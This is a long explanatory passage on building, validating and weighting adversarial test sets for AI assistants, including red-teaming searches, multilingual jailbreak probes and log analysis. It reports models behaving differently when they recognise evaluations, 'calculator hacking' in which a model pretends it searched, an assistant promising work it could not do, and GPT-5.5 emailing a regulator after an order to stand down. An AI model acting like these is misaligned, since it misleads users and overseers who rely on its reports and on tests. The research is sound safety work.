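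Wang, Chen and colleagues' success rates are more informative than the near-zero diversity score. Their version of Rainbow Teaming had an average success rate of 24.5% across the 20 models, ranging from 0.5% to 96.5%. The original archives exceeded 90% on their own targets, but they kept only winning prompts and the targets were older models. A tester shouldn't expect a new implementation to match those rates on a current model.

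### When to use a list, a search or training

A feature list is the best choice when the tests have to be the same for every model. The target doesn't influence what goes into the set, so a company can use the set to compare two assistants or check whether an update has made one worse. A list also needs the fewest attempts. In OpenRT's runs against GPT-5.2, searches used up to 9.44 million tokens, while simple templates used fewer than 200,000.

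Search is worth using when a tester wants the strongest test for each cell and can query the target many times. It also needs a reliable judge, because over thousands of rounds it can collect prompts that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Samvelyan and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their cybersecurity tests, where automatic judges counted every prompt in the archives as a success but human experts counted between 80% and 94%.

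Archive size quickly becomes a limit because each added cell requires more rounds. Rainbow Teaming used 2,000 rounds for 100 cells, or 20 per cell. At that rate, the supplier would need 7,200 rounds for its 360 scenarios, and many of those rounds would be long conversations. An archive covering only request types and languages would have 20 cells and need 400 rounds. The supplier could build this smaller archive and use its pairwise plan to vary the customer's situation, conversation length and channel.

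Search also depends on finding something to improve. If the assistant refuses every first attempt and every test scores zero, the scores don't separate near misses from hopeless messages. A judge that compares two failed attempts can help, as can a better rewriting model. Otherwise the archive may fill with tests that cover the list but are no stronger than those written from a plan.

Training makes sense for a developer that needs a steady supply of new attacks, especially to train its own models. It also takes the most computation. OpenAI used about as much computation for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. Smaller generators need much less, but as Tava's runs showed, their developers need to keep measuring variety throughout training.

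The supplier has one assistant and a few hundred tests, so a list and perhaps a small archive are enough. Training a generator makes more sense for the company that provides the underlying model, since each new release may resist the old attacks and fail in new ways.

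## Finding scenarios in real use

Lists, searches and trained generators all work from features that somebody chose beforehand, and none of them reliably reveals a missing one. Suppose the energy supplier's list leaves out customers who write on behalf of a relative, such as a woman who manages her father's account with his permission. The list has the request type "another person's bill", but no feature for permission.

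A generator might write such a message by chance. The labeller would file it under "another person's bill", which the set already covers, so the coverage figure would not change. A search would keep the message only if it scored higher than the test already in that cell, and no later step would deliberately generate more like it. A reward for novelty encourages unusual messages, but it doesn't identify which of them real customers would send.

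In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) uses this mechanism in a general argument against the view that human testers are becoming dispensable. Some readers draw that conclusion from several studies reporting that automated attackers find more weaknesses than human testers, at lower cost. Gaikwad replies that these studies measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a set of harms that developers fixed in advance, but can't measure how many harms the set leaves out. The omissions also follow a pattern, because the standard benchmarks come from teams in a few countries who write in English and assume US or UK law.

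Gaikwad gives precedents from two older fields. For about twenty years, academic cryptographers judged a system by the security of its mathematics. Then a 1993 survey of fraud at cash machines found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementations, deployment mistakes and human procedures. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

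The precedents show that a sound test can miss a whole group of failures for decades, but not that software cannot suggest additions to a list. A language model asked what the supplier's list lacks might well mention relatives. However, its suggestions would reflect its assumptions about a typical customer, and somebody would still have to find out which of the suggested scenarios occur in real use. Gaikwad says the argument would be refuted if an automated attacker confined to an English-centred list found harms specific to other places as often as local testers do. Gaikwad's study tests a narrower point and does not make that comparison.

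### The same 75 requests in six languages

Gaikwad took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and machine-translated them into five languages. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered every version, and a small classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad dropped the 25 copyright requests because they measured ability instead of safety. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. That left 50 standard requests and 25 "contextual" ones, which come with a passage of background text.

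| Language | Unsafe answers, standard (of 50) | Unsafe answers, contextual (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Of the 375 prompts in the five other languages, 35 (9.3%) got unsafe answers, compared with none of the 75 in English. Gaikwad reports a one-sided Fisher exact test with *p* = 0.0013, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if all the prompts had the same chance of an unsafe answer.

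That test treats the 450 answers as independent, but they come from 75 requests in six versions each. A request that gets past the model in Swahili may well get past it in Yoruba too, so 375 prompts carry less information than 375 separate requests would. The 35 failures could come from as few as ten requests. The *p*-value therefore overstates how broad the evidence is.

Comparing the languages request by request avoids part of this problem. Eight requests got unsafe answers in Swahili but not in English, and none got unsafe answers only in English. If language made no difference, the chance of all eight going in that direction would be 1 in 256. For Tagalog, with five such requests, it would be 1 in 32. This is decent evidence of a difference on these particular requests, but much weaker evidence about how the model would respond to other requests.

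The labels are a bigger worry. If the classifier wrongly flagged 9% of harmless answers in the other languages and none in English, the result would be the same even if every answer were safe. Gaikwad did not check for this with a larger classifier or native speakers. The 24% rate for contextual requests in Yoruba depends on six classifier labels that no Yoruba speaker has verified.

Machine translation can lower the measured rate by turning a harmful request into a harmless one, or raise it by hiding the harmful part so that the model answers something it would otherwise refuse. As a partial check, Gaikwad kept only prompts on which two translation systems agreed to some extent, and no language's rate changed by more than 2.4 percentage points. Gaikwad calls the measured rates a lower bound because translation loses the slang, euphemism and local references that attacks in other languages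 rely on. Translation may weaken the prompts in this way, but classifier errors could just as easily have raised the rates.

The probe also took its harms from an existing English benchmark. If the labels are right, it shows that adding a language exposes failures. It doesn't test whether the list of harms has gaps, and nobody needed local knowledge to think of adding languages. Its main practical advantage is that the whole pipeline ran on a laptop in about two hours.

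### Comparing tests with real queries

A tester with access to real conversations can check how much a test set differs from them. Kaur compared HarmBench and another public benchmark, AdvBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One comparison used weighted word counts and the other used sentence embeddings.

| Average similarity | Word counts | Embeddings |
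| --- | --- | --- |
| Between prompts within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts are thus 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to real queries. But Kaur doesn't report how similar the real queries are to one another, which we would need to know to interpret this ratio fairly. Two real queries, such as one about a recipe and one about a spreadsheet, may be just as dissimilar as a real query and a benchmark prompt.

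The missing number matters a lot. If every embedding has length one, the average similarities determine roughly how close the centres of the two sets are in direction:

similarity of centres ≈ between-set similarity / √(similarity within benchmarks × similarity within real queries).

With Kaur's embedding figures, three possible values for the real queries give very different pictures.

| Real queries' similarity to one another (assumed) | Similarity of the two centres |
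| --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 0.19 | 0.29 |

In the first case, the benchmarks would be much narrower than real use but centred in nearly the same direction. In the last, they would be about as narrow as real use but mostly about other topics. The first case seems more plausible, since people ask chatbots about almost everything.

Kaur also used two measures of the distance between whole distributions. The distances ranged from 0.014 to 0.022 between the two benchmarks, and from 0.014 to 0.020 between the benchmarks and real queries. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region. The distances do little to support "redundant", because by these measures the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from real use. The distance between two random halves of the real queries would have been a useful baseline here too.

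Kaur acknowledges that even a perfect comparison with these queries would have limited meaning. The collection shows ordinary use, and an adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use while closely resembling real attacks. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks. Kaur believes no such collection is publicly available and considers one a higher priority than larger benchmarks.

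In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests realistic while writing them. Their 300 tests, first released in September 2025, are for AI agents that search the web. The user's question is harmless, and the danger comes from one unreliable website that the researchers add to the search results. In the first step, which the researchers call scenario anchoring, the generator takes a description of a risk, such as misinformation, and produces a realistic situation in which a user might encounter it. It then plans the website's content, the harm and a checklist for judging the answer.

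A trial with one agent then removed tests where the harm never occurred and tests where it occurred even without the added website. This filter kept 31.3% of the draft tests about advertisements but only 6.8% of those about prompt injection.

To compare the questions with real chats, Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each one from 0 to 5 for a mixture of authenticity, real-world grounding, representativeness, bias and safety. They did the same for the first 500 items from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and for several benchmarks, including GAIA, a set of hard questions for AI agents.

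| Set | Score 5 | Score 4 | Score 2–3 | Score 0–1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeSearch | 72.0% | 8.3% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| WildChat | 51.0% | 24.6% | 18.4% | 6.0% |
| GAIA | 47.4% | 34.1% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 0.2% | 4.2% | 95.5% |

Dong and colleagues write that SafeSearch's scores mirror WildChat's, and they credit scenario anchoring. SafeSearch's questions look far more like ordinary requests than HarmBench's do, but HarmBench scores low mainly because its requests are openly malicious. GAIA's scores are closer to WildChat's than SafeSearch's are, even though GAIA's purpose is to find the limits of what agents can do. The comparison can't show that anchoring made the difference, because it doesn't include questions generated the same way without the anchoring step.

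The scores also apply to one question at a time, so they can't detect repetition, and Hu and colleagues' fidelity measure has the same limitation. The model generates the situations itself, so anchoring can make a test more believable without revealing a situation that the model wouldn't have produced anyway.

### Clustering conversations without reading them

The most direct way to find missing scenarios is to look at what users do. Reading their conversations takes too long and invades their privacy, so companies have models summarise them first. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes one such system, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. It works in four steps:

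1. A model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, language and number of turns, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar conversations into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and a summary for each cluster.
4. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.

Analysts see the clusters but not the conversations. The system drops clusters with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for identifying information.

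*Clio* (2024) found thousands of small clusters among a million conversations, including dream interpretation and disaster preparedness. It also found that Anthropic's safety classifiers sometimes missed harmful content when a user asked for a translation. Elder care was more likely to come up in Japanese and Chinese conversations than in others. A similar pattern in a supplier's logs could point to customers who write for their relatives.

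The supplier could run the same steps on its own logs and try to describe each cluster using the features already on its list. Those features would not fully describe "asking about a parent's bill with the parent's permission", so permission would become a candidate for the list. The supplier should then write new tests for it instead of copying a customer's message.

The privacy rules hide some of the rarest scenarios. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a scenario would have to make up at least 0.02% of the total to appear. If the supplier had only 20,000 conversations, the threshold would rise to 0.25%, and a scenario that occurred 40 times would be hidden. Lowering the minimum would reveal more scenarios but make individual customers easier to recognise.

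In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system, each on about 250,000 conversations. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions. Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind a misleading category. The researchers could first try their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but WildChat contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude conversations.

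Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains one common cause. If a question requires a judgement about every conversation, the model will supply one even when the conversation gives it no basis. For example, if the supplier asked which policy each customer was trying to get around, without allowing the answer "none", the model would label every ordinary billing question as an attempted violation, and the supplier would record attacks that never happened.

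Outsiders also see only part of the results. Anthropic removed or edited categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, which affected fewer than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study. It had a good reason, but these are the categories a writer of adversarial tests would most like to see. A privacy audit by researchers at Imperial College London failed to identify any user, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will hide more of the rare uses.

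### Looking for unhappy users

Logs can also reveal failures that nobody has listed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, OpenAI, 2026) describes using models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change. AI then groups the problems into common themes. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models.

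In one case, a user's ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro led to code that deleted entire rows of data. In another, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and gave delivery times. Neither user was attacking the model, but a tester could add ambiguous instructions and waiting for promised work to a list of scenarios.

However, a user's mood is a poor guide to successful attacks. A customer who talks the supplier's assistant into waiving a charge will probably thank it. Sheahan describes a similar case in which ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a scam. The system flagged the conversation only because the message itself expressed distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. Searching for policy violations would be a better way to find the supplier's waived charges than searching for frustration.

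### Replaying conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use a random sample of real scenarios, so they don't need a list. They take ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A model then audits the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimate how often each known kind occurs. After release, the researchers repeat the measurements on real traffic to check their predictions.

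The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying information. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. If the supplier applied the same rules, it would miss every conversation in which a customer sends a photograph of a meter.

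The method correctly predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common 92% of the time, counting only kinds whose frequency changed by at least half. Predictions based on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, production prompts that made earlier models fail, were right 54% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a report on that model's safety, also warns that error rates on these difficult prompts don't represent average traffic.

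Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, although the simulation was better for 8 of the 11 categories that had changed substantially. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched for something, occurred 21 times as often as predicted. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated system and the real one, not from the use of older conversations.

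Calculator hacking is also the best example of finding an unlisted behaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they checked.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests than traditional evaluations do, which matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A model asked to tell tests from real use classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the production rate.

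Replaying old conversations can't show how an attacker would adapt to the new model, because the user's messages are replies to the old one. A new product feature may also create scenarios that no old conversation contains. The sample will usually miss rare failures too. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

Most outside testers don't have access to such logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations instead. The estimates were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations from 2023 and 2024. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user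 messages, so WildChat would be a poor place to look for failures that build up over many turns.

Longer private logs can fill that gap, but they make the research less open. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses real conversations to test how chatbots respond to users with delusions. The conversations are long and full of personal circumstances, which may be hard to reproduce in simulated tests. The researchers released their code but not the conversations, so other testers can use the method but can't check how varied the cases are.

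### Incident reports and who files them

Incident reports describe failures that have already happened. A tester can note who was involved, what they wanted, how they reached the system and what the system did, then try to describe the case using the existing feature list. Suppose a complaint to the energy ombudsman describes an assistant that refused to discuss a disabled man's bill with his registered carer. The supplier would again find that its list has no feature for permission, and that its tests count every refusal to discuss someone else's bill as a success.

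*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) automates part of this work. Its generator retrieves cases from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and writes new adversarial inputs that keep the original harm but change the wording. Each input must then pass three checks: it belongs in the test's domain, the source supports its label, and its quality is good enough.

The generator starts from a short list of topics and generates subtopics before it searches for incidents, so it may never find an incident outside those topics. A tester who wants to find entries missing from the list should read the incidents first and sort them afterwards.

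It is also unclear how much the incidents contributed to the results. Models' rankings on the new safety tests were almost unrelated to their rankings on nine older ones (a correlation of −0.016, where 1 means identical rankings). Two of the older tests measured whether a model's output contained harmful language, and the other seven measured whether it refused harmful requests. Using only those seven raised the correlation to 0.67, so much of the disagreement came from mixing two kinds of test rather than from new scenarios.

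The main reply to Gaikwad, also based on incidents, is that the list will grow without any change in who does the testing if developers fix failures they learn about after release. Gaikwad accepts that this helps and points to a 2023 study in which translated prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with 9.3% in the new probe. The two studies used different models and methods, so the drop is only weak evidence of progress.

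Gaikwad answers that developers can fix only the problems they hear about. Incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they include too few of the harms to people in remote or marginalised communities. An Urdu-speaking customer who gets a bad answer about disconnection may never find the complaints form, let alone speak to a journalist, so fixing reported problems faster would not help them.

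This answer works better against incident databases than against logs. The Urdu conversation is in the supplier's logs whether or not the customer complains, and a random sample can include it. But if 200 of 20,000 conversations are in Urdu and the minimum cluster size is 50, a problem specific to Urdu speakers would have to affect a quarter of the Urdu conversations before it could form its own cluster. The supplier could avoid this by sampling more Urdu conversations. Logs still leave out people who never try the assistant, perhaps because a neighbour told them it was useless.

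### Testers from other places and professions

People with different backgrounds can name situations missing from both the list and the logs. In 2024, OpenAI said it chose outside testers for their expertise in fields such as natural science and cybersecurity, their knowledge of regional politics, and the languages they speak. Its own staff set the first priorities, and the outside testers then refined or expanded them. OpenAI turned the results into automated evaluations it could repeat on later models.

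The order of these steps affects what testers can find. If testers receive a finished list and a target number of successful attacks, they will do the same job as a generator, only more slowly. Gaikwad therefore recommends measuring how efficiently a method searches a stated list separately from how quickly it adds new harms to that list. Automated methods should do well at searching the list, and outside testers are most likely to be useful for adding to it.

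Gaikwad cites two projects that support this division of labour. UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from queries by 155 African experts in various fields, found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages. Work on STAR, a testing framework, found that testers catch the failures their own backgrounds prepare them to expect. That is a reason to recruit outsiders, but each of them will also have blind spots.

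Microsoft has started to recruit more widely. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026, with gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. It is also building a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and technical fields who can take part in tests directly. The gifts come without conditions, so the laboratories can study problems that Microsoft hasn't thought of, but they don't have to fill any particular gap in its tests. The amounts can be modest. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that the University of Washington received $25,000. Microsoft has not yet reported any failures that the programme found.

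The supplier could begin with a debt adviser, a carers' charity and a few Welsh, Polish and Urdu speakers who help neighbours with their bills. It should ask them to describe situations before it shows them the feature list, because people tend to focus on what is already on a list. The debt adviser might mention customers who share one meter with another household, and the charity would almost certainly mention relatives. Once either situation has been identified, a generator can write a hundred variations of it.

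## Choosing, checking and weighting the tests

The energy supplier may end up with 5,000 candidate messages from its pairwise plan, its logs and the situations its outside advisers described, but only have the budget to run 400. Some candidates are faulty and would give a misleading result whatever the assistant did, so the supplier has to repair or remove those first. It then has to choose which of the remaining messages to run and decide how much each result should count.

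### Copies and wrong labels

Near-duplicates are the easiest fault to find, because a person only has to read the pairs with high similarity scores. How to handle them depends on where they came from. If a generator wrote the same request for a waived charge 40 times, 39 of the copies are redundant. If 40 real customers sent it, the repetition shows how common the request is. The supplier can still run a single copy, but it should record that the copy represents 40 messages.

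Wrong labels do more damage, because they can cause a correct answer to be counted as a failure. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this happens with generated pictures. They tested image models, not language models, but their tests resemble the supplier's. Each requirement has a condition and a rule. For example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, a driving model must not accelerate. An image generator produces pictures that should meet the condition, and a program checks whether the model follows the rule. If the model breaks the rule on a picture that doesn't meet the condition, the failure is a false positive.

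In ten cases the tested model had failed more than 10% of its tests. For each case, several of the researchers independently inspected 30 randomly chosen failures. They judged all 300 pictures realistic and disagreed about the condition in only 1.7% of them. Their estimate was

false-positive rate = share of tests that failed × share of inspected failures that did not meet the condition.

The false-positive rate was below 11.5% in every case, but it is a share of all tests, not of failures. For one driving requirement, the pictures were supposed to show a road clear for 10 metres, but all 30 inspected failures had a vehicle closer than that. Probably all or nearly all of the failures for that requirement were false, and the false-positive rate was 11.3% only because about 11.3% of the tests had failed. When the researchers changed the generator's training pictures, one test in 1,000 failed,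 and that failure was false too.

The supplier should therefore read some failures from every group of tests, since a sample from the whole set could easily miss one bad group. It should also read some passes, because a message that was meant to demand a waived charge but only asks what the charge is for will nearly always pass.

Human labels need checking too. Mozumder and colleagues looked at ten photographs that their software had rejected, although people had labelled them as showing glasses and wavy hair. One showed no glasses and four showed no wavy hair.

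### Invalid inputs

A generator can also score well by producing inputs that nobody could handle. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators, again for image models. The table gives each one's attack success rate, followed by a measure of how different its pictures look from the originals (lower means more natural).

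| Generator | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Large photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepHunter | 38.2%, 0.45 | 6.0%, 0.23 | 2.3%, 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 1.0%, 0.17 | 90.0%, 0.61 | 42.6%, 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1%, 0.12 | 83.8%, 0.29 | 32.0%, 0.30 |
| SinVAD | 89.0%, 0.29 | 80.2%, 0.56 | 100%, 0.94 |

SinVAD's perfect score on large photographs isn't meaningful, because its output included plain black images. Mzoughi and colleagues observed that higher success often went with less natural pictures. But on handwritten digits, AdvGAN had both the highest success rate and the most natural pictures, so a tester shouldn't accept strange inputs as necessary for effective testing.

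Invalid inputs are harder to define for text. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) counts a test as valid only if some sequence of actions would pass it, and reports checking that even the hardest tests had a solution. This definition also works well for text, where the supplier could keep only messages to which its staff can write a passing reply. That would remove impossible requests but keep odd ones that can be met.

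Discarding invalid tests can skew the set. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes a method that rewrites benchmark questions in many writing styles and drops rewrites that fail a check on their meaning. The pass rate varies with difficulty, so the surviving questions may be easier on average than the original set. Suppose 90 of 100 easy requests and 45 of 100 hard ones survive. If the assistant fails 2% of the easy requests and 20% of the hard ones, its failure rate is 8% on the survivors but would have been 11% on the original set. Weighting each difficulty level by its share of the original set corrects this.

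### Signs that a message is a test

A valid and realistic request can still look like a test. Williams and colleagues' detector recognised nearly every traditional evaluation, and its reasoning suggests that it relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. Williams and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2, the model being tested, explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

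*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested whether such signs change behaviour. The researchers gave four models otherwise identical prompts with different short notes added, in six languages. A note announcing a formal safety evaluation shifted the models' measured behaviour by 13.8 points on harmful requests and 3.9 points on harmless ones, compared with a note presenting the conversation as ordinary use. Two weaker hints shifted it by 9.0 and 7.1 points on harmful requests. A careful tester wouldn't announce the test, so the largest figure overstates the usual problem. But the effect was greatest on harmful requests, which are common in adversarial test sets.

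The supplier can remove the most obvious clues by hand, such as customers named "Test User" and bills of exactly £100. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) automates a more thorough revision using Petri, an Anthropic tool. In Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools while the target model responds. In the paper's version, the auditor drafts four candidates for each step. A copy of the target model points out what makes each candidate look like a test, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy chooses the most realistic result.

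To measure the effect, the researchers showed the target model two transcripts at a time, one from an audit and one from real use, and counted how often it ranked the audit as more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit about 50% of the time.

| Target model | Ordinary audit | After revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
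| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Revision helped in every case, but the targets still recognized most audits. The scores may also overstate the method's benefit, because copies of the same model guided the revisions and judged the results.

The revisions also pulled the tests away from their purpose, most of all for GPT-5.5, where a score for following the original instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5 considered the test's specific goal in only about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The more lifelike audits no longer combined documented wrongdoing with a blunt order to stand down, which had led GPT-5.5 to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Its measured misbehaviour therefore fell, although the model was the same. If the supplier rewrites a message to sound more natural, it should relabel the message afterwards, because the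 customer may no longer be asking for anything forbidden.

When an assistant uses tools, the tools in its tests have to be realistic too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank, where any tool that could change something returned an invented reply. The tests caught failed tool calls, but they couldn't cover delays, stored data or side effects. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the tools that coding agents use. A detector mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the model had access to the original conversation, the code, past tool replies and read-only services.

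### Choosing tests under a fixed budget

Once the faulty tests are gone, filling 400 places by ranking messages on how many failures each has exposed before can select messages that expose the same faults. Suppose earlier versions of the assistant had four known faults. Message A exposes faults 1, 2 and 3, message B exposes 1 and 2, and message C exposes only 4. With two places, the ranking selects A and B, which together expose three faults. A greedy method selects A, then the message that exposes the most faults not yet found, which is C, and so finds all four.

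*FAULTLENS* (Liu, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) measured how much this matters for generated programs rather than chat assistants. The study used twenty short Python programs that decide which database indexes to switch on. The researchers planted faults such as shifted thresholds and ignored records, and had 1,620 or 2,700 possible tests for each program. For each task, they learned a test order from three of the five programs and counted the planted faults it exposed in the other two.

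| Tests run | Ranked by past failures | Greedy | Greedy plus diversity | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 55.2% | 86.4% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| 8 | 66.5% | 96.4% | 91.9% | 76.9% |
| 16 | 77.7% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 89.2% |
| 32 | 81.8% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 95.6% |

Simple ranking did worse than random choice at every size in the table. A supplier that keeps only its most successful attacks could easily make the same mistake.

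The "greedy plus diversity" method takes every other test from a list that ignores past results. Each test added to that list is the one that covers the most features not yet covered, such as a new period or a new type of input. With fewer than 16 tests, this variety lowers coverage. But when Liu and colleagues withheld a whole family of faults while learning the order, then tested for that family, variety raised average coverage of the unseen families from 84.6% to 94.9% with 32 tests. Coverage of faults that shifted the program's timing still reached only 68.8%.

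The size of that gain may not carry over to chat assistants. The programs always give the same output for the same input, and the features that defined diversity, such as time periods and threshold cases, closely match how the researchers planted faults. Random choice might also provide much of the same protection, since it can't overfit to past faults. It exposed 95.6% of faults at 32 tests in the ordinary comparison, though that figure counts every fault equally and the 94.9% averages over families and tasks.

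If the supplier runs only a handful of tests after each small update, past failures are a better basis for choosing them than variety. With 400 tests, it can choose half of them for variety.

The best way to select tests also depends on what the tester wants to know. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 strategies on 17 models that classify computer code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Choosing inputs the model was uncertain about worked well for finding failures early. Using features based on the model's internal representation of the inputs was more reliable for estimating its accuracy. The results varied substantially between tasks and models, so a supplier shouldn't adopt a strategy only because it performed best on a different task or model.

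### Flat, traffic and harm weights

To estimate how often an assistant fails in real use, the supplier should weight each group's failure rate by the group's share of real attempts:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of attempts in group *g* × failure rate in group *g*).

The table compares two imaginary assistants, with the attempts divided into four groups.

| Group | Share of real attempts | Assistant A | Assistant B |
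| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short English chats | 70% | 0% | 5% |
| Long English chats | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| English phone calls | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Other languages | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| **Flat average** | | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| **Traffic-weighted average** | | 0.92% | 3.5% |

For A, the weighted sum is 0.70 × 0% + 0.20 × 1% + 0.08 × 4% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.92%. A looks five times as bad as B on the flat average, but B would give in to real customers nearly four times as often.

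The judge's mistakes in the largest group strongly affect the weighted average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same weighted sum but lets the judge's error rates differ between groups. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of good answers in short English chats and made no other mistakes, a perfect assistant would get the same results as B. The same error confined to other languages would add only 0.1 percentage points. The supplier should therefore check the judge most carefully on short English chats, the largest group.

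Traffic shares are much less useful for deciding where to look for failures. Suppose one of the four groups has a fault that appears in 10% of attempts, and nobody knows which one. With 25 tests in each group, the supplier has a 7% chance of missing the fault. If it divides the same 100 tests in proportion to traffic, that chance averages 34% across the four groups, because the smallest group gets only two tests.

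Lin and colleagues provide evidence for spreading tests evenly. They tested trained agents on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The agents failed between 0.06% and 0.23% of random tests. Lin and colleagues' method, PRT, places each new test in a large gap left by earlier ones, starting with the region the testers expect to be hardest. The table gives the average number of tests each method needed to find its first failure.

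| Task | PRT | Random | Reward-guided search | Archive search | Trained generator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole on a cart | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 1,617 | 658 |
| Spacecraft landing | 70 | 533 | 616 | 567 | 836 |
| Car on a hill | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 656 | Over 96,000 |
| Walking robot | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,789 | 4,008 |

The methods that concentrated their tests missed whole regions of failure. On the car task, the trained generator found a failure in only one of 20 runs. On the pole task, the archive search (a version of MAP-Elites) missed the failures in one region, and Lin and colleagues report that more tests would hardly have helped. These results are the best argument for spreading tests evenly, because an even spread misses fewer failures when nobody knows where they lie.

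However, PRT's speed came partly from good guesses about difficulty. Random testing also covered the whole space but needed two to eight times as many tests. On the car task, the guess was slightly off, and a search guided by the agent's rewards found a failure in about a fifth as many tests as PRT. An even spread has a clear meaning for a car's position and speed, but for the supplier it depends on how the list divides customers. Splitting "other languages" into Welsh, Polish and Urdu would raise their combined share of a flat set from a quarter to a half.

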